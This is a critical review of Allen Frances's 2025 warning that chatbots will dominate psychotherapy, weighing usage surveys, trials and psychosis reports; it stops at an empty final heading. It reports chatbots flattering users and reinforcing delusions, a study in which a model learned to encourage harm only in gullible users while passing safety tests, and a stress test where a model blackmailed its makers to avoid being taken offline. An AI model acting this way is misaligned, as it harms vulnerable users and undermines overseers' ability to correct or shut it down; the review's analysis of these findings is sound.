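# Allen Frances's 2025 warning that AI chatbots will soon dominate psychotherapy

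## The article, its author and its origins

*Warning: AI chatbots will soon dominate psychotherapy* (2025) is an article by the American psychiatrist Allen Frances in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Frances predicts that chatbots will soon draw most people with everyday problems and mild mental disorders away from human therapists. He also expects them to seriously harm people with more severe conditions. He uses "psychotherapy chatbot" to mean any AI conversation program that people turn to for psychological help. This includes both products designed for therapy and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so it matters which kind a given study tested.

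Frances is professor and chair emeritus of psychiatry and behavioral sciences at Duke University. He chaired the task force that produced DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of mental disorders and their diagnostic criteria. He later became a prominent critic of overdiagnosis, the labeling of ordinary distress as a psychiatric disorder. The 2025 article reflects that criticism. Frances calls the boundary between disorder and normality "very fuzzy", fears that long conversations with a chatbot will lead people to over-identify with their diagnoses, and blames the DSM and insurers for a focus on individuals that has left family therapy neglected.

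The journal received the manuscript on 12 June 2025, accepted it on 23 July and published it online on 20 August as an open-access "Feature". The *Journal of Psychiatry Reform* republished it in May 2026. The article contains no new data, and Frances acknowledges that his opinions and predictions rest "mostly on intuition and experience, not facts", because researchers had done little work on AI therapy and had run only a few randomised trials. Six of his 21 references are to newspapers and news sites, and he relies on one of them, the *Farmingdale Observer*, for the startling claim that AI systems rewrite their own code in rebellion. The article is expert opinion, and his long career lends more weight to what he writes about patients and therapists than to what he writes about software and markets.

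Frances sets out to cover the benefits and dangers of chatbot therapy, its likely impact on human therapists, and ways for them to adapt. He lists eleven benefits, including skilful conversation, low cost and availability at any hour. His fourteen dangers range from addiction and loss of privacy to dictatorship. He expects human therapists to lose most of their healthier patients. He argues that they should adapt by retraining for the work that AI does badly and by campaigning together for regulation.

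The abstract and main text contradict each other on how chatbots will affect human therapists. In the abstract, Frances writes that therapists "expect to win in competition for most healthier patients" and must therefore retrain. In the main text, he writes that they "cannot really expect to compete" for such patients. The abstract seems to be missing a negative, since therapists who were about to win would have no need to retrain, so the main text is the version to follow.

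### The terms of the argument

Frances divides patients into milder and severe cases. Milder cases are everyday problems and mild anxiety or depression. Severe cases include psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), bipolar disorder, suicidality and eating disorders. He thinks chatbots' tendency to validate users helps people with milder problems and endangers people with severe ones.

Therapy helps partly through the therapeutic alliance, the bond and agreement on goals between patient and therapist, which predicts how well therapy works. Frances reports that users feel understood by chatbots and believe the programs care about them. But he also holds that companies put engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, above patients' welfare. A company that keeps its users by pleasing them may end up with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter users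 even when they are wrong or at risk.

A human therapist can respond to a delusion with reality testing, which means helping the patient check the belief against the facts instead of simply affirming it. If a chatbot affirms the delusion and the patient gets worse, the result is iatrogenic harm, meaning harm caused by the treatment. Frances has since come to favour hybrid therapy, as he explained in an interview with Webb (2026), *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*. In hybrid therapy, a human therapist treats a patient who also openly uses a chatbot under the therapist's guidance.

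### ELIZA and Joseph Weizenbaum

Frances opens and closes the article with the story of ELIZA, which historians usually count as the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, letting the patient lead and mostly reflecting the patient's words back. Frances writes that Weizenbaum wanted to find out whether a program could pass for human, but recoiled when people gushed about ELIZA's empathy. According to Frances, he "immediately abandoned all work on ELIZA" and spent the remaining 40 years of his life warning that chatbots threaten humanity. In the closing paragraph, Frances compares him to Dr Frankenstein, trying and failing to kill the monster he had made.

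The program was simple. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) explains that certain key words in the user's typed sentence triggered rules. A decomposition rule split the sentence into pieces, and a reassembly rule built a reply from them. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, the program replied "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". If it found no key word, it printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, since the patient assumes that the request has a purpose.

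Frances is right about how people reacted. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. The warning Frances quotes, that nobody should give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", is also genuine and comes from Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

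Weizenbaum continued the work, contrary to the claim that he dropped it at once. In the same 1967 paper he announced that he had replaced the old program with a new one he had written, also called ELIZA. It could hold three scripts at a time and do calculations, and the script he demonstrated asked questions where DOCTOR would have replied as if it had understood. Given the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program first asked whether a ball was a circle or a sphere. A colleague at MIT had written another script that taught students how to synchronise distant clocks.

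Weizenbaum also expressed little horror in the paper. He told the story of his secretary as proof that the illusion of understanding worked, and he called the DOCTOR program "certainly fun". He complained that it concealed its misunderstandings, and he wanted later versions to expose them. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who had advised him on earlier work, planned to use conversational programs with real patients, and Weizenbaum's only stated doubt was that technical problems would delay this for a very long time.

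Weizenbaum set out his moral objection in full in his 1976 book, a decade after the first ELIZA paper. He wrote there that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* traces his break with Colby to the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic value. In 1984 Weizenbaum said he detested the idea of computerised psychiatry, and he held that view until his death in 2008. This history suits Frances's subject better than the Frankenstein version, because therapy was the use that Weizenbaum could not accept.

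Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints. On this reading, the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, had little to do with the design, though Weizenbaum did propose experiments that he called a form of it. He had been suspicious of the illusion of machine intelligence since at least 1962, when he wrote that anyone who builds an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool observers for a while. The reactions to ELIZA are therefore unlikely to have surprised him completely. The story of abandonment still has some truth, since he never ran the experiments on misunderstanding that he had outlined.

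He could not have killed ELIZA anyway, because other programmers had copied it. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research firm BBN, wrote a near-copy from the published description. Cosell's version spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobby magazine printed another imitation, short enough for owners of the first home computers to type in.

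None of this much weakens Frances's inference, which depends only on people having warmed to a crude program. But according to the 1967 paper, Weizenbaum told his subjects to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did, the replies quickly stopped making sense. ELIZA is therefore good evidence that people will confide in a machine and supply most of the meaning themselves, but weak evidence that they would choose a machine over a therapist when they needed treatment.

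### From the 2021 debate to the 2025 warning

The *British Journal of Psychiatry* had already printed a debate on a similar question in 2021, *Will artificial intelligence eventually replace psychiatrists?* (2019). The psychiatrists Christian Brown and Giles Story argued that it would, against Janaina Mourão-Miranda, a computational neuroscientist, and Justin Baker, a psychiatrist. The journal had accepted the text in October 2019, about three years before the release of ChatGPT, and Brown and Story conceded that no AI could yet converse flexibly enough to conduct a psychiatric interview.

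They thought this would change, and that the human relationship would not protect the profession when it did. They argued that people readily see feeling and intention in machines and are sometimes more honest with a computer than with a person. If artificial psychiatrists turned out "cheaper and measurably as effective", economics alone might bring them into mass use. Mourão-Miranda and Baker replied that AI copes badly with cases unlike those in its training data, whereas a human psychiatrist can fall back on common sense and knowledge of the patient's life. They added that psychiatrists disagree about diagnosis so often that developers have no agreed right answers to test a program against. They also feared that cheap AI would become the only care available to people with little money.

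The two sides differed most over what to assume without evidence. Brown and Story saw nothing in human interaction that a machine could never simulate, so they thought the only question was when one would. Mourão-Miranda and Baker knew of no evidence that computers would end up treating patients better than well-trained people, and expected the data to favour people. Frances draws on both sides. His argument about milder patients, which stresses cost, convenience and candour, is close to Brown and Story's, while his doubts about AI in unfamiliar and chaotic situations are close to Mourão-Miranda and Baker's. Yet he cites the debate only once, to support his forecast that most healthier patients will drift to AI, and does not mention that half of its contributors disagreed.

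Frances first addressed the subject in *Will Computers Replace Psychotherapists?*, an essay for the website Psychotherapy.net. The essay is undated, but it ends with an answer from ChatGPT that gives September 2021 as the program's last update, which suggests it was written in 2023. The editors had invited the piece, and his granddaughter suggested putting the same question to the chatbot. ChatGPT replied that programs like itself could not replace human therapists, and Frances took the fluency of this "false modesty" as further proof that they would. He told Webb in 2026 that the episode left him "intrigued and terrified". He also told Webb that the essay took him "many hours", though at the time he had said it took 90 minutes.

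Frances had made the main prediction before the 2025 article. Asked whether AI would replace human therapists, he answered that it would replace "probably most therapists", and sooner than people thought. But he judged the chatbots of the day "far from ready for prime time" and likely to do great damage, and he wanted the US Food and Drug Administration to require extensive testing before their release. He offered therapists few consolations, one of which was that the change would take time, "perhaps decades". He also portrayed Weizenbaum as a milder figure, who discouraged exaggerated claims for ELIZA and any clinical use of it. The 2025 article added that Weizenbaum suddenly abandoned the work.

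By then Frances had reversed his verdict on quality, calling modern therapy chatbots "credible, often excellent, therapists". In the essay he had complained that computer therapists could not learn from each patient how best to respond to them. Now he praised them for recalling past sessions and adjusting to the user's style and vocabulary. He could point to some new research, including a randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment and a report that people now used AI for therapy and companionship more than for anything else. But he based the verdict on his own reading of recent chatbot sessions, which had "all been good, some brilliant". He does not say how many he read, who selected them or which programs produced them.

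His timetable also shortened. The article's title includes "soon", though he acknowledges in the text that nobody knows how long therapists have. In the essay he gave young people "a resounding 'No!'" on whether training as a therapist was a mistake, but by 2025 he was "much less confident" about what to advise. The largest change is in which patients he expects human therapists to keep. In the essay he expected computer therapists to have experience with every type of psychological problem, and human therapists to survive because a substantial minority of people would always prefer a person. In the article they survive mainly because severe cases need them, so the forecast now depends on how well chatbots serve milder cases.

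## Why Frances expects chatbots to win most patients

Frances's reasons for expecting chatbots to win most patients are spread across his discussion of their benefits and dangers and his advice to therapists. He argues that chatbots cost little or nothing and answer at any hour, and that people feel understood by them and find it easier to tell them secrets. Their conversation is already good and will get better. The companies that own them are rich enough to undercut human therapists and win contracts from insurers. These companies can also train chatbots on transcripts of remote sessions with human therapists, who then help build their own replacements. He expects most healthier patients to move to AI as a result, though some will always prefer a person.

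### Which steps have evidence behind them

Frances cites no sources for his claims about price and convenience, but they are the easiest to accept. He says many chatbots are free because companies want users' data now and market share later. Some charge a monthly fee, "usually around US$200", for better voice and visual features, but even that is roughly the price of one or two private sessions with an American therapist. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, asked adults who had used AI for health information why they did. Of these, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19% could not afford to see a provider. The answers cover physical as well as mental health, so they are better evidence of why people ask AI about health than of why they would choose an AI therapist.

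He also gives no source for his claims that users "consistently report" feeling understood and that they disclose more to a machine. Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga offer some support in a later review, *A bridge, not a destination* (2026), which covers earlier studies where users' ratings of their alliance with a chatbot sometimes matched ratings from face-to-face therapy. They add that users may be projecting a relationship onto the program, much as ELIZA's users did.

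Frances bases his view of how well chatbots converse on sessions he read himself and on a paper by Jones and Bergen reporting that modern chatbots pass the Turing test. That test involves ordinary conversation and shows little about therapy. Kuhail and colleagues (2024), whom Frances also cites, provide better evidence. They showed 63 therapists transcripts of sessions with a human therapist and with a chatbot. The therapists told them apart only about 54% of the time, close to guessing, and on average rated the chatbot's sessions higher. Frances doesn't mention this result, which supports his impression that chatbots sound like skilled clinicians, though a good transcript doesn't prove that the patient got better.

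Frances cites no sources for the economic steps in his argument. He writes that AI companies are signing contracts with cities to provide remote human therapy at an apparent discount, then using the transcripts as training data worth far more than the discount. He names no company or city. The claim matters for privacy, but the forecast could hold without it, because by his own account chatbots became excellent therapists before any such scheme had time to help. The forecast depends much more on whether insurers will pay for chatbot treatment, which he predicts without giving evidence.

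### Three meanings of "dominate"

Frances doesn't say how he would measure whether chatbots "dominate" psychotherapy, or give a date by which they will. He comes closest when he predicts a day "not too distant in the future" when almost everyone will consult an AI coach or therapist many times a day. He could mean at least three things: chatbots might host most conversations about personal problems, serve most people who seek psychological help, or deliver most paid treatment. Chatbots could do the first without taking any paying patients from therapists, whose livelihoods depend on the third.

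Frances makes the strong claim in his abstract that psychotherapy has become "the single most frequent reason people use artificial intelligence". Researchers can measure how much of chatbot use concerns personal problems, but they can't calculate the chatbots' share of all conversations about personal problems, because nobody counts those between friends or within families.

### Is therapy the most common use of AI?

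The claim comes from a ranking that Marc Zao-Sanders, co-founder of the training and consultancy firm filtered.com, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. He gathered online posts about generative AI, mainly from Reddit, and sorted them into 100 uses by what he called "expert-driven curation". Each use received scores from 0 to 10 for reach (how widely people had adopted it) and for value. "Therapy/companionship" scored 9 for reach and 7 for value, and rose from second place in 2024 to first.

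A blog post, *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025), reproduces the entry with four of the comments Zao-Sanders chose to illustrate it. Only one commenter describes using AI for support, to cope with a brain injury. Another suggests building an app for lonely people, a third predicts that lonely people will make AI copies of those who rejected them and have the copies declare their love, and the fourth has seen a thread in which others discussed using AI for support. The ranking therefore reflects what people talk about as well as what they do. It also combines therapy with companionship, and Frances's abstract leaves out companionship.

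In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) explains that therapy and companionship ranked first with only about 4% of his data because he had divided the rest among so many other uses. About a fifth of his use cases concerned learning and education, for example, and a list with a single entry for learning might have had a different winner. He defends the method by arguing that anonymous posters reveal intimate uses and show how strongly they feel about them. That is a fair reason to treat the ranking as a guide to what matters to people, but a poor reason to treat it as a measure of how common each use is.

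AI companies can count conversations directly. OpenAI's economists and David Deming, an economist at Harvard, analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations for a study published in September 2025. An automated classifier sorted the messages into 24 topics, and "relationships and personal reflection" accounted for 1.9% of them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also divides messages by purpose: 49% were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests for the program to produce something, and 11% were "expressing", a mixture of personal reflection, exploration and play. OpenAI has an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a practical tool, but its 1.9% is not far from Zao-Sanders's 4%, and he attributes the difference to method.

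Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found a similar share. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges prompted by an emotional or psychological need. The category included coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay and advice about other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Many people use Claude for work, and Anthropic warns that products built for companionship or therapy may show very different patterns.

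Newer studies suggest that personal use is growing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classed about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance. This new category covered anyone asking what to do in their own life, and over a third of those conversations concerned careers or money, so the figure does not mean that emotional use doubled in a year. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people still used ChatGPT mostly as an adviser or assistant, but increasingly as a companion. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), self-expression became much more visible in 2025, and conversations about relationships and personal reflection ran longer than practical ones such as translation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found a large and growing share of expressive use.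 It also found that OpenAI's 24 topics put some self-reflection under more general categories, so 1.9% is probably too low. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) again ranked therapy and companionship first, this time among 12,637 use cases from a wider range of websites, but it still covered only uses that people had chosen to post about.

Frances is therefore wrong about frequency, though a small share of such a large total can still involve a very large number of people. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives a total of more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and more than 700 million weekly users. At 1.9% of that total, about 47.5 million messages a day concerned relationships or personal reflection, or some 330 million a week. If each person sent 20 of these messages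 a week, about 17 million people were sending them. If each sent only five, the number was about 66 million, nearly a tenth of all users. The number of messages per person is an assumption, but in either case more people were writing to ChatGPT about their private lives each week than most national health services could see.

### How many people turn to chatbots for help

Surveys count people directly, but the results depend heavily on the question. KFF asked about mental health information or advice, which includes looking up symptoms. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about emotional support. For teenagers, Pew's McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked about emotional support or advice. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental* (2026) reports a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which researchers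 asked about mental health advice.

| Survey | Sample | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| KFF | Same sample | Talking through personal mental health concerns, as with a companion | 9% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support, ever | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
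| KPRC Click2Houston | Americans aged 12 to 21, 2025 | Mental health advice | 19.2% |

The KFF row closest to therapy is talking through concerns, at about one adult in eleven. KFF also found that 28% of adults under 30 had sought mental health information or advice from AI, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. All these percentages include people who were not looking for help from anyone, so chatbots' share among people who did seek help must be larger. None of the surveys isolates that group, so it is unknown how close chatbots are to serving most of it.

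For "almost everyone" to consult an AI therapist, many people would have to change their habits. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and roughly seven in ten of these think they are unlikely to start within a year. But a later poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults now use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. If use keeps rising at a similar rate among people now under 30, Frances's prediction could come true for their generation long before it does for their parents'.

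### Would anyone pay for it?

None of these surveys measures paid treatment. A free conversation with ChatGPT doesn't count toward chatbots' share of that market, though it may reduce demand for human sessions. Frances gives no figures for insurers' payments, subscriptions to therapy products or therapists' caseloads, which he would need to show that chatbots were winning paying patients.

The most important study he cites on that point is a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built for mental health treatment. Its developers are Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a data scientist, both at Dartmouth College (Hughes, 2026, *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*). Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and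 put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. In the eating disorder group, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. People on the waiting list improved too, but much less. Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. Staff reviewed the chatbot's messages throughout and contacted participants when a conversation suggested danger or the chatbot had given an unsuitable reply.

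The trial supports Frances's view that chatbots can help milder cases, but Therabot is a counterexample to his claims that people in technology, not clinicians, create chatbots and that nobody tests them in rigorous trials. The eating disorder group, which was close to the patients he considers unsuitable for chatbots, also improved, though less than the others. The results apply to a purpose-built program under human supervision, whereas the surveys mostly concern people using general-purpose assistants alone. Because the comparison group received nothing, the trial shows that Therabot is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist.

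Frances also cites a meta-analysis by Zhong, Luo and Zhang (2024), who pooled 18 randomised trials of chatbots with 3,477 participants. They found small improvements in depression and anxiety, largest after eight weeks of use, and no substantial effect three months later. That last result is discouraging for anyone expecting chatbots to replace a full course of therapy, although it comes from older and weaker programs.

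Direct comparisons with human therapists are rare. In one, Liana Spytska (2025) randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones to daily use of a chatbot called Friend or to three one-hour sessions a week with a human therapist. On two standard scales, anxiety fell by 45% and 50% with therapists and by 30% and 35% with the chatbot. The therapists did clearly better, but their patients had far more contact with them than most patients ever receive. An insurer could still conclude that the chatbot provided about two-thirds of the benefit for a small fraction of the cost. If Frances is right about paid treatment, this will probably be why, and chatbots would not first need to become as good as therapists.

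### Replacement or added access

Even widely used, effective chatbots would displace therapists only if people used them instead of seeing a therapist. Much of the evidence suggests that chatbots are reaching people who had little access to care. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had sought mental health information or advice from AI, compared with 14% of insured adults, though some of the gap is because uninsured adults are younger. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not see or afford a professional. Nearly two-thirds of the young users in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study had told nobody about their use, so their parents and doctors may not have known that they wanted help.

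Other people use chatbots alongside professionals. KFF found that 42% of those who used AI for mental health information followed up with a mental health professional, and 7% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek such care. The 42% figure is based on only 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points. It also doesn't show that the remaining users gave up on therapy, since some had minor questions and others may already have been in treatment.

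Some people who try or consider a chatbot do not want it to replace a therapist. Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga analysed 7,949 comments on ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. The comments were moderately positive overall, and commenters valued chatbots as a bridge where human care was missing. But many found them comforting but too quick to validate, or thought they could not reproduce a real encounter with a therapist. Earlier research they review includes similar complaints about generic, robotic and impersonal replies. Their sample is skewed towards people motivated to comment, and the video with the most comments appeared in September 2022, before ChatGPT, so some of the criticism concerns cruder programs.

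Young people's heavy use of chatbots does not reflect great faith in them either. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults. Among those under 30, 41% thought that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and 23% thought the opposite. For stress, they split almost evenly, 32% to 30%. This resembles Frances's distinction between milder and severe cases, and suggests that many people would accept a chatbot for ordinary stress but want something else for an illness.

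Outright replacement is the hardest to detect, because researchers would have to know what each user would have done without the chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom its users would otherwise have asked. The closest hint comes from a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, which HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and 27% said they did not want to pay for one. The survey concerned health care in general, but people who could pay and would rather not are the patients Frances expects therapists to lose. Many of them may try a chatbot first and never look for a therapist, so a survey taken today would record them as people who had no therapist to begin with.

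## The dangers he describes and the safeguards he asks for

Frances expects chatbots to win patients because they make people feel understood, and he traces their worst danger to the same quality. He argues that companies build chatbots to please users because they profit from engagement. Agreement pleases most people, so the chatbot validates whatever a user thinks or feels, "however bizarre or dangerous", and can strengthen a delusion, a suicidal plan or an eating disorder.

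Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she feels foolish for stumbling over her words in a meeting. It replies that anyone would feel that way and that one bad moment does not cancel years of good work. The reply makes her feel better and does her no harm. Now suppose a man writes that his neighbours flick their porch light on and off to send him messages. The chatbot, equally supportive, calls him perceptive and asks what he thinks the messages mean. It sounds sympathetic and seems to share his belief, which gives him a reason to keep watching the light. A therapist would acknowledge that this must be frightening, then ask what else could explain the light and how he has been sleeping.

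Frances gives little evidence that chatbots are designed mainly for engagement. In the article he asserts that engagement has the highest priority in their "algorithmic DNA". He repeated the claim later in 2025 in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots*, written with Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University. Their source for it is a page on "referral engagement rate" from a guide to marketing analysis. Companies have a commercial interest in heavy use, but that does not prove they train chatbots to maximise it. The two technical papers he cites are more useful here, though he uses both for claims they don't support.

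### What his technical sources tested

Frances writes that "stress tests" have shown chatbots encouraging people to expand on their "weird thoughts" and act on impulse. His source is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task, none involving a user with disturbed thinking. The assistants had to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, defend correct answers when a user doubted them, answer trivia questions after the user had suggested an answer, and analyse poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet.

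The assistants were sycophantic. They praised a text more when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. A user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause. Developers commonly train assistants by asking people to choose the better of two replies, then favouring the kind of reply they chose. In 15,000 such pairs, people were somewhat more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views, and this match was one of the best predictors of their choices. They also favoured truthful replies. This supports Frances's view that training can turn a chatbot into a flatterer, but the pressure came from raters' preferences and did not depend on a developer trying to increase use, so a charity that trained a chatbot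 on the same ratings could also produce a flatterer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what Frances fears. He cites it for the danger that companies will use patients' secrets to sell them things, but its experiments did not involve advertising. The researchers took a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drug use or violence, and approved when it encouraged them. The model began to encourage such behavior after a few rounds of training.

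The researchers then made the users more realistic. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background notes on these users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful impulses while giving everyone else suitable advice. Adding safety examples to the training made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Standard sycophancy tests did not detect this behavior because they contained nothing to trigger it.

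Another language model played the users, and each therapy conversation was a single exchange. Williams and colleagues had also decided in advance that some users would reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that training on users' approval can produce a chatbot that harms only vulnerable users, but not whether any company has released one. Such a chatbot could also pass the safety tests that Frances wants by treating the average user well.

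### What happens to people with severe problems

Better evidence for the claim about stress tests appeared in June 2025, the month Frances submitted his article. A psychiatrist had posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy with ten popular chatbots, and several encouraged him to kill himself. Elaine Shen and colleagues later ran a more systematic test, which JAMA Network published in March 2026. They gave three versions of ChatGPT messages containing psychotic symptoms, along with ordinary messages for comparison, and clinicians rated the replies blind. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reported that all three versions often gave replies that were inappropriate or only partly appropriate. GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people used. If people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor, they may also be more likely to rely on the weaker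 free version. The test used models from 2025, so its results may not apply to newer ones.

Chatbots fail in similar ways in real conversations. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions, including dangerous ones. All the users were delusional, so the logs cannot show how often chatbots make people ill.

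*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a search of hospital records by clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, who had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had psychosis linked to using a chatbot, or about one in 7,700. The chatbot rarely set off new symptoms. In 64% of these cases it had worsened existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the subject of the delusion.

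That proportion does not give the risk to a psychotic person who talks to a chatbot every night, because most of the 215,712 patients presumably had no psychosis and some will never have used a chatbot. The records would also miss cases where nobody asked about chatbots. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But the months after the release made up more than half of the study period, and chatbot use was growing, so the timing is only weak evidence that the model contributed.

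The Boston psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, but he told the Harvard Gazette that it never came (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026). There are convincing individual cases, however. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot, though a single case cannot show whether she would have fallen ill without it.

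### An old pattern with a new partner

The psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that "AI psychosis" is a familiar illness, much older than chatbots, with new content. People with psychosis have long worked the technology of their time into their delusions, believing that the radio, and later the television, was sending them special messages. The Vanderbilt records support this view. Besides the 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbots, the researchers found another 28 who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used a chatbot.

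However, Carlbring and Andersson accept that chatbots often reinforce delusions. A viewer who thinks a television newsreader is talking about him gets no reply, but a chatbot can agree with him, ask for details and help him develop the belief. They want developers to detect psychotic language early, acknowledge the user's distress without endorsing the belief, and pass worrying conversations to trained staff.

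Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, hypothesize a feedback loop. A lonely or anxious person turns to a chatbot, which affirms a frightening explanation of how they feel. The person becomes more convinced of it and withdraws from the people who might have offered a more mundane one. The published cases, many of them from news stories, could also be ordinary psychotic illness with AI as its theme, illness brought on by stress, mood disorders, or strange beliefs that fall short of psychosis. The reports lack the detail needed to tell these apart.

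Frances claimed in the article that chatbots can gravely worsen serious problems people already have. That claim is fairly well supported for psychosis. In his recent interview with Webb, he spoke of "chatbot-induced" psychosis, which is harder to defend. Justin Angel, a software engineer whom Frances interviewed in October 2025, said researchers still had to determine whether sycophancy causes psychosis.

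On eating disorders, Frances and Ramos describe characters on Character.AI, a role-playing platform, that posed as weight-loss coaches and promoted starvation diets to teenagers. Promoting harmful advice is worse than agreeing with users too readily, and a company that eliminated its chatbot's sycophancy would still have to remove these characters.

### Dependence, exploitation and control

Frances's remaining dangers concern people who may not be ill. He fears that a chatbot companion that is always available and never annoying will make human company seem not worth the trouble. He says only that such companionship "may be" as addictive as internet gaming, and a stronger claim would have been hard to support at the time. Angel also listed the link between heavy chatbot use and isolation as an open question.

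The commercial dangers are less speculative. People tell chatbots their secrets, and Frances expects the companies that store those secrets to use them to market products, including psychiatric drugs, to the users most likely to give in. Even a chatbot that gave flawless therapy could expose its users' secrets. Frances told Webb that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection of conversations with a therapist, so a parent's late-night confessions could turn up in a custody case.

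He also warns that chatbots state falsehoods with confidence and sometimes lie to cover them up. Angel put the rate of such false answers at 0.6% to 2% for the best chatbots, but the figure comes from a test of summarising short documents. Errors about someone's marriage are harder to count because there is no document to check them against. As evidence of bias, Frances cites an experiment in which five chatbots compared the heads of the companies that made them, and each favoured the head of its own company. He worries more, though, that chatbots will carry hidden assumptions about which behaviour is normal.

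Frances takes his fear that a dictatorship could use therapy chatbots to brainwash its citizens from Weizenbaum, a refugee from Nazi Germany, and gives no example of it. Williams and colleagues found that their model learned to agree strongly with each user's politics, however extreme. This risk is less centralised than propaganda, because such a model would harden people's existing views instead of pushing everyone towards one view.

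Frances also warns that chatbots may pursue aims of their own during therapy, and reports that one blackmailed its programmers when it "feared" they would take it offline. He and Ramos later acknowledged that this happened in a stress test run by the chatbot's maker, Anthropic. The test is a reason to take the general problem seriously, but it did not involve patients.

### What he asks for

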